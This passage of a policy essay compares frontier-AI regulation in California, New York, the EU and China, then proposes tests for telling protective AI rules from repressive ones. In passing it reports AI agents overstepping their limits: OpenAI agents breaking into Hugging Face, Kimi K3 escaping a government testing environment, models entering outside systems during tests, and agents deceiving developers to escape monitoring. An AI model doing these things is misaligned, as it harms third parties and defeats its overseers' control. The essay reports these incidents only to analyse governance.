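| | California | New York | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Filing since 2023 |
| Who must comply | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of public services that can sway opinion |
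| Duty on catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | None specific |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay | Serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | Depends on the law broken |

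These laws mostly require disclosure. A company in California may decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it publishes its approach and follows it. China's filing system hardly addresses frontier risk and exempts models that a laboratory uses only internally, although it looks stricter because a chatbot needs clearance before its public launch. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

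The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in California's law. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if catastrophic risk has materially increased and the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers may meet neither definition. The law's thresholds are also a weakness, because a dangerous model can fall below them as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

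EU law could place a heavier duty on some Chinese developers than Chinese law does. The EU's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. If a Chinese developer puts such a model on the European market, EU law requires it to assess catastrophic risks, which no binding Chinese rule requires. It is unclear whether the AI Office could enforce this against a company with no European staff.

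The American federal government opposes strong AI rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". Two months later he rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* ask why a country without even a basic federal framework keeps trying to lead the conversation on AI safety. The question is fair, because the American duties on frontier risk come from a few states, and the federal government is trying to weaken those duties.

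### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights limits Beijing's control more than any gap in its rules does. The CAC can order a chatbot offline in China, but it cannot delete copies of the model that people have downloaded abroad. TC260 warns in Framework 3.0 that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

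On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then one of the most capable open models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the next day Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that it performed as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. It refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. Breaking into a simulated network is easier than breaking into a defended real one, but the comparison still matters because Anthropic limits who can use Mythos and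 watches for misuse, while Kimi's developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because it could have stopped them. That seems reasonable if officials considered the question, but there may have been no agency responsible for doing so, since the filing rules cover services offered to the public in China and not the worldwide release of weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI technologies, but Concordia AI said these do not mean the end of open weights.

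One developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has been more careful on its own initiative. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it delayed releasing the weights and gave the most sensitive hacking features only to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, and Z.ai published a register of 2,436 it had found in 269 open-source projects. But the company admits that it will not control how people modify the model after the release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

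Open release also has safety benefits. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Defenders who have a model's weights also don't need a foreign company's permission to use it. Regulators need to weigh whether attackers or defenders gain more from open release, and the answer probably changes as models become more capable. Because released weights can't be recalled, a government that allows open release by default can change its decision only for future models.

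### What the public learns about failures

Both OpenAI and the victim disclosed that break-in. In August METR, an independent evaluation group, published its own investigation of the agents' behavior and apparent motivations. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered real outside systems during tests.

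Information about Chinese models has come mostly from abroad. In August 2026 the American security firm Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment built by the British government, as reported in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Two weeks earlier, and only a week after the model came out, British and American government testers had released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could work this fast because anyone can test a model with open weights. Outsiders can learn far less from the weights about what happened inside Moonshot while it was training and testing Kimi.

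Organisations in China can publish findings about dangerous AI behaviour. Beijing-based Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors frontier risks. It reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese researchers have also published many studies of agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misbehaviour as legitimate work.

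No Chinese developer seems to have published a detailed account of its own agents getting out of control, and no official investigation of such an incident seems to have named the company. This may be because Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips, run fewer agents and have fewer accidents. They may also watch their agents less closely and fail to notice accidents. Or they may have noticed and told only the government, which already receives reports of serious cybersecurity incidents without having to publish them.

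How much the silence reveals depends on how likely an incident would be to come out. If p is the chance that a serious incident happened, and d is the chance that the public would hear of it if it did, then after hearing nothing the chance that one happened is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that an accident has happened at a laboratory in each of two countries. In a country where an accident would have a 90 per cent chance of being disclosed, hearing of none lowers the chance that one happened to about 9 per cent. Where disclosure has only a 20 per cent chance, it lowers it to about 44 per cent. The lack of Chinese disclosures is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are safe, and equally weak evidence that they are hiding accidents.

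American disclosure has limits too. Companies choose much of what they publish, and METR could investigate only with access to OpenAI's records. California's emergency agency receives incident reports confidentially and publishes anonymised summaries. But when a company, its victim, an outside evaluator and a state prosecutor each describe the same event, it is hard for any of them to omit the most damaging facts.

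### The power to switch a system off

Defenders of strong state control argue that it would help a government contain an AI system that escaped human control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) sketches how the Chinese government could respond to a rogue system by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing's centralised authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster.

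The Chinese government has cut off internet access across whole regions, notably in Xinjiang in 2009, and no Chinese court would stop an order to close a data centre. In an emergency that unfolds in hours, a state that doesn't have to justify its decisions first could save time.

Democracies can also order shutdowns. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an export-control directive from the American government, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Later that month the administration was still debating how to allow the models' release again, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). So even a president who dislikes AI regulation took two of the world's most advanced models off the market with a single directive. Under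 the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or recall a model that poses a systemic risk. China may have a broader and faster version of this power, with less chance that anyone will challenge it.

A shutdown order comes only after somebody notices that the system is misbehaving, tells a person with authority, and convinces that person. All of this has to happen before the system has copied itself or finished what it was doing. It takes longer to report the problem and convince the person in charge when officials and companies fear punishment for bad news. A domestic blackout would not stop a Chinese model running on servers abroad. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told reporters that neither government seems prepared for a real loss of control.

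The opposing argument is that a state trying to win a technological race may lack the motive to use its powers, however great they are. China's AI+ targets, its Five-Year Plan and the rent cuts that local governments offer to AI firms encourage faster adoption. Advanced AI could also strengthen the military and the security services, and the leadership would have to give up some of that advantage to restrain the technology.

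American leaders have similar motives, so motives alone do not separate the two systems. The lack of rules for military AI does not separate them either, since the EU's AI Act also excludes military and national security uses. The systems differ in who can object to a reckless government project. In a democracy, legislators, courts and journalists can find out about such a project and sometimes stop it, though secrecy often prevents this. If the Chinese military or a state laboratory trained a dangerous model, only the leadership, whose project it would be, could intervene.

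### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei's September call for the industry to pace itself included a role for China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal a Cold War tactic.

Amodei's proposal gave Beijing reasons for suspicion because it also aimed to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and supported continued export controls on advanced chips. Su considers AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China will not put at risk on terms set by American firms. Wagner nevertheless sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, since Framework 3.0, released around the same time, covers many of the same dangers.

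Xi Jinping has spoken repeatedly about the most dangerous AI systems. In Shanghai in July he said that AI should "always remain under human control". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he returned to the theme at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted new limits. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down, and Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

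Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on 13 September that gives the clearest sign of how the country's security establishment sees the matter. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted the country to quickly build a comprehensive system for preventing AI risks. Chen took his examples of danger from the United States, naming Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

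A minister who fears foreign models may well support better monitoring at home, but may also want China to have equally powerful models as soon as possible. Chen's article is therefore evidence both that Beijing takes frontier risk seriously and that it will keep racing. In May 2026 a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not made up their minds about it. The documents since then fit that description.

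Beijing's refusal of a slowdown proposed by the head of an American company is weak evidence of how it regulates, since Trump opposed the slowdown too. It would be better evidence if Beijing delayed or restricted one of its own leading models because of a catastrophic risk, without getting anything from Washington in return. There is no public example of this so far. The third view of Chinese regulation would predict this absence, because few people can see the harm and the remedy conflicts with the state's aims.

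### What nuclear safety suggests

China already regulates one dangerous and prestigious technology with some success. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, founded in 1984, belongs to the environment ministry and answers to the Party like every other Chinese agency. It licenses each stage of a nuclear plant, from choosing the site to dismantling the reactor, and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The government reported in a 2019 white paper that no Chinese nuclear power plant had had an event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale.

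Foreign experts have checked some of this work. At China's invitation, teams organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its nuclear regulator in 2010 and 2016. The 2016 team found that the regulator had carried out most of the earlier recommendations. China also submits reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which other member states can question.

China's response to the Fukushima disaster is the best evidence for the view that an authoritarian state can restrain an industry it values. Five days after the earthquake of March 2011, the State Council ordered inspections of existing nuclear plants and stopped approving new ones until October 2012. It did this even though China had the world's largest nuclear construction programme and the accident had happened in another country. The AI incidents of 2026 also happened mostly abroad, but so far they have led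 to a new edition of a voluntary framework.

The case also shows how little the public may hear about safety problems. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French partner in the Taishan plant in southern China, had warned the American government of an "imminent radiological threat" there. Two days later the Chinese regulator said that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that no radiation had leaked outside. Its account may well have been accurate, and the operator shut the reactor down for repairs at the end of July, but the world learned of the problem because Framatome needed American permission to help.

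*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail, is sceptical that Chinese regulators can be independent. It cites the country's financial regulators, which lost their apparent autonomy when the politics changed, and describes AI enforcement as selective and uneven. It adds that this need not be fatal, because competence, transparency and oversight can matter even where true independence is unrealistic. China's nuclear regulator is evidence for this. It has never been independent of the Party, but it has engineers, foreign reviewers and the power to withhold a licence.

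AI regulation in China has only parts of this. The CAC can withhold clearance for a public launch, but nobody licenses the training of a model or its use inside a company, and there are no resident inspectors. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has proposed, though China's standards allow developers to hire outside assessors. A regulator that already has staff at dozens of nuclear plants would have little reason to object to such monitors in principle, and the companies that train the most capable models are far fewer than the plants.

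Foreign inspection would be harder to copy from nuclear safety to AI. The IAEA's safety reviews are voluntary even for reactors, and China's military nuclear facilities are closed to them. An AI laboratory's secrets are also easier to steal, since an inspector with enough access to evaluate a model might be able to take it. The incident channel agreed in September is a much smaller step than inspection, since it is mainly a way to communicate.

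The most important differences between nuclear reactors and AI models are physical. A reactor takes years to build and stays in one place, and its accidents release radiation that neighbouring countries can measure, whereas a model can be copied in minutes and the copying releases nothing that other countries could detect. Companies can also publish a model for anyone to download, a problem China's nuclear regulator never faced with reactors.

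## How to judge quality and tell protection from repression

Foreign experts could check China's nuclear regulator against international safety standards. No such standards exist for AI regulators, so people who want to compare them often turn to general rankings of countries. None of these rankings measures whether a government's AI rules reduce harm.

### What the existing indices measure

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators include Regulatory Quality. The Bank compiles the indicators from 14 surveys of households and firms and 21 sets of expert assessments. The World Justice Project, an American non-profit, counts regulatory enforcement among the eight factors of its Rule of Law Index. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance. V-Dem rates democracy, and Freedom House rates internet freedom in its annual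 *Freedom on the Net*. Two measures deal only with AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI first appeared in 2024, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes the other.

| Measure | What it asks | Scale | How China and others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Quality | Do people think the government makes rules that help private business? | 0–100 | Singapore has long been near the top and China below the middle |
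| Regulatory enforcement (World Justice Project) | Do agencies enforce rules without bribery, delay or unfair procedure? | 0–1 | China does much better here than on limits to government power |
| OECD indicators | Does the government consult people, estimate a rule's effects and review it later? | 0–4 for each | Regular scores cover OECD members and the EU, so not China |
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | Are elections free, and do courts and parliament limit the government? | 0–1 | China about 0.04, Denmark about 0.88 |
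| *Freedom on the Net* | Can people get online, speak freely and keep their privacy? | 0–100 | In 2024: China 9, Turkey 31, United States 76, Iceland 94 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Does the country have policies and activity on AI and human rights? | 0–100 | The Netherlands came first in 2024 |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | What do a government's AI policies provide on paper? | 1–5 | No full national scores yet |

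*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines Regulatory Quality as perceptions of a government's ability to make and carry out policies that "promote private sector development". A rule that protected teenagers and cost chatbot companies a lot of money could lower the score, so despite its name, the indicator doesn't measure how well regulation protects people.

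Perceptions have some advantages. Jiang and colleagues argue that they reveal gaps between the law and its application, and that a government can't easily improve them by changing a few policies that an index tracks. But ideology and recent events also influence perceptions, and people in authoritarian states may be afraid to criticise the government in a survey. The indicators are also too coarse to show the effect of any single policy, as their makers acknowledge.

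The World Justice Project's factor is closer to what we want because it measures enforcement. But it covers regulation in general, from labour to the environment, and a government can enforce a bad rule efficiently. The OECD indicators cover procedure, so a government that consults widely and reviews its laws on schedule will score well even if it ignores what it hears.

The framework by Prabhakar and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to assess AI policy itself. It has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic effects. An evaluator first freezes a list of all the official documents in force on a given date, then scores each sub-criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision that supports the score. If the evaluator can't determine whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" rather than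 scoring it 1. This rule matters for China, where much of the detail is in standards and guidance that foreigners find hard to locate or translate.

The paper compares the policies of eight jurisdictions, including China, but leaves scoring their complete policies to future work. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU and South Korea would get a 5 for their AI laws and Singapore would get a 2 for its voluntary guidance.

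That example also shows how little an overall score can reveal. Each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the total, the feasibility category has six criteria, and legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under one of these. The gap of three points between the EU and Singapore therefore changes the total by at most

3 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.025

on a five-point scale. The difference between a binding law and voluntary advice almost vanishes. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with the category results. They also stress that a high score says nothing about whether anyone enforces the policy or whether it works.

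### The problem of circularity

Some of these indices count democratic features as part of good governance. That is reasonable for measuring how well a country protects its citizens' rights, but it is a mistake to use such an index to test whether democracy improves regulation, because democratic features raise a country's score regardless of how well it regulates.

Suppose an index is the average of a democracy score and a score for how much regulation reduces harm, and that the two scores are uncorrelated and have the same variance across countries. The correlation between democracy and the index will still be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher who saw this correlation might conclude that democracies regulate better, even though democracy was unrelated to how much regulation reduced harm.

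The problem can be harder to see when two indices share sources. The World Bank uses many of its sources for more than one of its six indicators, and Jiang and colleagues warn that correlations between the indicators partly reflect this overlap. This is one reason they don't combine the six into a single score. It is also a reason to be cautious about any chart that compares the World Bank's indicators for political voice and regulatory quality.

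Authoritarian states can still score well on Regulatory Quality. V-Dem classifies Singapore as an electoral autocracy, yet businesses and experts have rated its regulation among the best in the world for many years. This is evidence that an authoritarian state can regulate in ways that companies find competent and predictable. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a state would protect people from harm caused by the government or an industry it values.

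### Seven tests for a single rule

Judging individual rules is more useful than judging whole countries, because the same government can both protect children and silence critics. Seven questions help distinguish protection from repression, and an outsider can look for signs of the answer to each.

| Test | Sign of protection | Sign of repression |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the rule? | People were hurt, or experts showed a danger | Someone embarrassed the rulers |
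| Whom does it protect? | Mostly users and other ordinary people | Mostly officials or the ruling party |
| How narrow is it? | It restricts the harmful function or item | It restricts a whole service, or uses terms that could cover almost anything |
| Can people contest it? | Those affected get reasons, and appeals sometimes succeed | Those affected never see the decision, or appeals almost always fail |
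| Does it bind the state? | Government systems and officials have the same duties | Only private companies and citizens do |
| Can outsiders measure the results? | Researchers can check whether the harm fell | Only the government has the data |
| Do errors get corrected? | Officials change a rule that fails | Court rulings and bad results change nothing |

Governments can write anything in a preamble, so the first test should rely on dates and events. Researchers can check what happened in the weeks before the rule, who complained first, and whether the authorities had ignored the same problem when it affected people without power. For the second test, they can count the duties in the rule's text.

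It is hard to judge from the law alone whether people can effectively challenge official decisions, because nearly every country has an appeals procedure. The share of appeals that succeed is a better sign. If a thousand people appeal and nobody wins, the process is probably a formality.

Democracies can fail these tests too. The Australian government kept Robodebt going long after tribunal members had begun to rule against it, so the scheme does badly on correction. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s would do poorly on narrowness, since it closes whole platforms to a whole age group. It would do well on measurement, because researchers have been following the same young people over time.

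### How to code a rule

Readers asked whom a rule protects tend to answer from a quick impression, which usually matches their opinion of the government. Counting the rule's duties by whom each one protects makes the answer easier to check. The people doing the counting need to agree beforehand on what counts as one duty and how to decide whom it protects.

As an example, the table sorts the duties in six of the 32 articles of China's companion rules by beneficiary, using the Geopolitechs translation. Each numbered item or paragraph that requires a provider to do or avoid something counts as one duty. The beneficiary is whoever would suffer first if the provider broke that duty: users and other individuals, the public at large, or the state.

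| Article | Subject | Users | Public | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Forbidden content and conduct | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | Users in distress or danger | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | Minors | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | An easy way to leave a conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | Complaints and appeals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | Safety assessments for the regulator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Three-quarters of these 16 duties mainly protect users. Under Article 19, for instance, a chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave and may not keep talking to hold their attention. Article 8 bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. A full assessment would classify every duty, including more political ones such as the clause on "core socialist values" in Article 11.

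Two people should code the same text independently. A second coder could easily disagree about three of these duties. One item in Article 8 forbids content that tries to obtain state secrets, trade secrets or private information, so it could protect either the state or the user. Both duties in Article 22 involve assessments for the regulator, and a risk to national security is one of the grounds that make an assessment compulsory. If the second coder assigned all three duties to the state, the two coders would agree on 13 of 16 duties, or 81 per cent.

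Some of that agreement would be luck, because both coders assign most duties to users. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder assigns 12 duties to users, 3 to the public and 1 to the state, and the second assigns 11, 1 and 4. Coders who assigned duties at random in these proportions would agree about 54 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.59, which is moderate. The coders would need a clearer instruction for duties with two beneficiaries, and should then test it on articles they had not yet seen. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for their own scores, because a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. The beneficiaries have no such order, so unweighted kappa is suitable here. They also recommend calculating agreement before the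 coders discuss their differences, and keeping the original scores.

The choice of what to count as one duty can affect the results even more than the choice of coder. The first item of Article 8 is a single sentence that bans 13 kinds of content, from inciting subversion to spreading rumours. If we count each kind separately and assign five to the state, six to the public and two to individuals, the total rises to 28 duties. The share that protects users then falls from 75 to 50 per cent, and the share that protects the state rises from 6 to 18 per cent. Someone who wanted to praise or condemn the rules could pick the unit that suited them, so coders should fix the unit in advance or publish both results.

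A count also treats all duties as equally important, although officials may enforce one every day and another never. Article 30 sets the highest fines for cases that harm someone's life, health or safety, which suggests that the drafters took user protection seriously. But it applies only where no other law sets a penalty, and other Chinese laws punish political offences much more severely. Researchers should therefore code enforcement actions in the same way as the text. If 75 per cent of the duties benefit users but only 10 per cent of the penalties do, the penalties are the better guide to the regulator's priorities.

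### Turkey's block of Grok posts

The clearest case of repression among actions against AI comes from Turkey. In early July 2025 xAI loosened the filters on its chatbot Grok. Grok answered questions in Turkish on X with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, according to a pro-government channel cited in The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025). It also insulted religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Around the same time, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler. On 8 July its account said the company was removing inappropriate posts.

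Prosecutors in Ankara asked a court to block Grok content, citing a threat to public order, and the court agreed early on 9 July. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the prosecutors also opened an investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. The transport minister said that Turkey had not banned Grok completely but would do so if necessary.

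The order covered 50 posts, although many headlines announced a ban on Grok. X deleted some of the posts and hid the rest from users in Turkey, and the chatbot stayed available. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that there was also a broader ban order, which nobody carried out. In September another court order targeted Grok's whole account on X, and X did not comply with that one either. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that nobody yet knew which court had issued it, and a decision by an unknown court is difficult to appeal.

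The court used Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law. *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, by the Turkish free-expression association İFÖD, explains the article in detail. The article lets judges block content to protect lives, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. In urgent cases, the presidency or a ministry can ask the telecoms regulator to order a block before a judge rules. Internet companies must carry out the regulator's order within four hours. The regulator must send the order to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge must rule within another 48.

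This is faster than almost anything in the European or Chinese AI rules, and it has safeguards on paper. Turkey's Constitutional Court has ruled that judges may use the article only when content is obviously unlawful and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD examined 1,388 decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the lower judges had applied this test in none of them. Most copied the wording of the law without explaining what danger the content posed. Judges blocked 828 addresses under Article 8/A in 2024 and more than 6,300 in 2025, when the authorities arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and tried to suppress the protests that followed.

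Appeals rarely succeed, though İFÖD describes an exception. In December 2025 a judge blocked Armut.com, a site for hiring tradespeople, over one advertisement for an unauthorised ambulance. Five days later the court lifted the block because it could have blocked only that page. The site had no political importance, which may have made it easier for the judge to admit the mistake.

Much of this evidence comes from one source. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor, co-wrote İFÖD's annual report, and Reuters and other outlets also quote him as an expert on the Grok case. İFÖD campaigns against these blocks and has had its own announcements blocked. But it lists decisions by court, date and number, so others can check its claims. The basic facts about the Grok order are not in dispute.

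Turkey's government says its insult laws protect the dignity of the presidency, and Germany also punishes some insults to politicians. But in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, whose system Turkey joined voluntarily, ruled for a man whom Turkey had prosecuted for insulting the president. The court said the law needed to change because it gave the head of state special protection. By 2025, Turkish prosecutors were using insult laws against a chatbot's posts.

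### Four actions compared

The table applies the seven tests to Turkey's July order, Indonesia's block of Grok in January 2026, China's companion rules and the EU's ban on AI "nudifiers". A 2 means the signs of protection are clear, a 1 means they are mixed, and a 0 means they are absent or nearly so. A question mark means it is too early to judge. The scores are illustrative, and a second scorer might change several of them.

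| Test | Turkey: 50 Grok posts | Indonesia: Grok block | China: companion rules | EU: nudifier ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0: insults to the president and others | 2: sexual images without consent | 2: dependence and harm to minors | 2: sexual images without consent |
| Beneficiary | 0: mainly the president and national symbols | 2: mainly women and children | 1: mostly users, but also the Party | 2: the people in the images |
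| Narrowness | 2: only the listed posts | 1: the whole chatbot, but for 22 days | 1: one kind of service, with a broad list of banned content | 2: one function |
| Contestability | 0: appeals almost always fail | 1: no court needed first, but courts can review it | 1: companies can sue over a fine but can't get a court to annul the rules | 2: courts can overturn decisions and the law |
| Binds the state | 0: judges ignore constitutional limits | 0: the regulation covers private operators | 1: covers public services, not internal state systems | 1: exempts military and national security uses |
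| Measurement | 0: nobody defined the threat to public order | 1: anyone can test Grok, but the ministry judges compliance | 1: reporters can test apps, but assessments go to the regulator | 2: anyone can test the websites |
| Correction | 0: insult prosecutions continue despite the European ruling | 1: lifted on promises, with a threat to block again | ? | ? |

Turkey scores points only for narrowness. Its order affected far less content than Indonesia's, which switched off an entire chatbot for everyone in the country. Turkey would look like the more careful regulator if we judged only by how much each government blocked, but its order was meant to protect the president from mockery. The scores should not be added up, because narrowness doesn't make up for that purpose.

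Indonesia's case for blocking Grok is stronger in its purpose than in its procedure. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that the communications ministry first examined Grok and found that it lacked adequate safeguards against turning people's photos into pornography. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* reports that the ministry began investigating on 7 January, three days before the block. The ministry called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and demanded an explanation from X.

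Companies and citizens can challenge such orders, at least afterwards. In 2020 a court in Jakarta ruled that the government had broken the law by restricting the internet in Papua in 2019, though the ruling came long after access had returned.

Indonesia let Grok back after X promised in writing to strengthen its technical safeguards, restrict some features and respond faster to incidents. According to ANTARA, the state news agency, an official called this "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would keep checking. The promises, as ANTARA describes them, contained no figures, so an outside researcher could test whether Grok still digitally undressed people but could not determine whether X had kept its promises.

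Malaysia, which blocked Grok a day later, is a useful comparison for the first two tests. Fortune (2026) reports that its regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, before the block, so the companies had some warning. But the regulator's complaint listed "obscene" and "indecent" images alongside ones made without consent. A nude picture of a consenting adult does not harm anyone the way a fake one of a classmate does, and a rule that treats them alike protects public morals as well as victims.

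The EU's ban does best in the table, but it came much later than Indonesia's block, and most of the popular nudifier sites were still accessible on the ban's first day. The tests help show whether a rule is meant to protect people and has safeguards against abuse, but a rule can pass nearly all of them and still not work.

### Rules that protect and repress at once

Many rules both protect and repress, and the repressive part may matter only later. Indonesia blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation that gives the government what ANTARA calls broad authority over platforms that fail to moderate "prohibited" content. That category includes material that disturbs public order, so a minister could use the same power against a protest movement. Literasi Hukum's *"Intermediary Liability" Issue* points out that the regulation frees platforms from liability for what users post only if they take down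 banned content and give the authorities information about users. The police could use that information to find someone who makes abusive images of children or to find an anonymous critic.

Turkey's internet law also has ordinary uses. The gendarmerie has used it against illegal betting and drug sales. In 2024 Turkey blocked the gaming platform Roblox over alleged child exploitation, a concern other governments share. Roblox set up a Turkish company in May 2025, with capital of 35 million lira, to comply with the law, but İFÖD reports that the block lasted through the rest of the year. If the authorities had published the safeguards they wanted, outsiders could tell whether Roblox had failed to provide them or the government wanted more control over the company.

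One way to assess a rule that mixes protection with repression is to ask whether the protection would still work without the repressive part. China's ban on virtual partners for minors would work just as well if chatbots were allowed to contradict "core socialist values", so the government can't justify the political clause as a way to protect children.

In other parts of the rules, protection is harder to separate from repression. Providers must step in when a user mentions suicide, which they can't do without monitoring very private conversations. In Geopolitechs' translation, the rules forbid passing the data to others without consent, "except as otherwise provided by law", which could let the police obtain it. Removing the monitoring would also remove the help for people in danger. It would be better to keep the monitoring but delete the data quickly and require a court order for access.

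A government that loses a power under one law can also regain it under another. Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled Article 9 of the internet law, which politicians and businesspeople had used to remove news reports about themselves. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) found that they then made similar requests under Article 8/A, citing "national security" or "public order". Anyone who looked only at Article 9 would have recorded the annulment as a successful correction. Researchers therefore need to track what type of content disappears as well as which law officials cite.

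Courts also make only a small share of blocking decisions. Nazli reports that Turkey blocked about 310,000 web addresses in 2024 and that court rulings accounted for 938 of them, or 0.3 per cent. The telecoms regulator was responsible for most of the rest. Grok's case therefore involved more legal process than most website blocks do.

### Do the tests assume liberal values?

Defenders of the Chinese or Turkish approach can object that these tests favour liberal democracies. People in some societies may care more about social order or respect for leaders than about the right to sue a regulator, and on this view a rule should not score lower for protecting what they value. Prabhakar and colleagues admit that their framework contains value judgements, such as the weight it gives to enforceable rights, and that others could reasonably choose differently.

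The objection is much stronger against some of the tests than others. Measuring results and correcting errors are useful whatever a government wants to achieve. A leader who cares only about stability still needs to know whether the companion rules have reduced dependence, and loses by keeping a rule that doesn't work. The tests of contestability and of whether rules bind the state depend more on values. Someone who thinks a wise government should have the final word may consider it an advantage that nobody can overturn its decisions.

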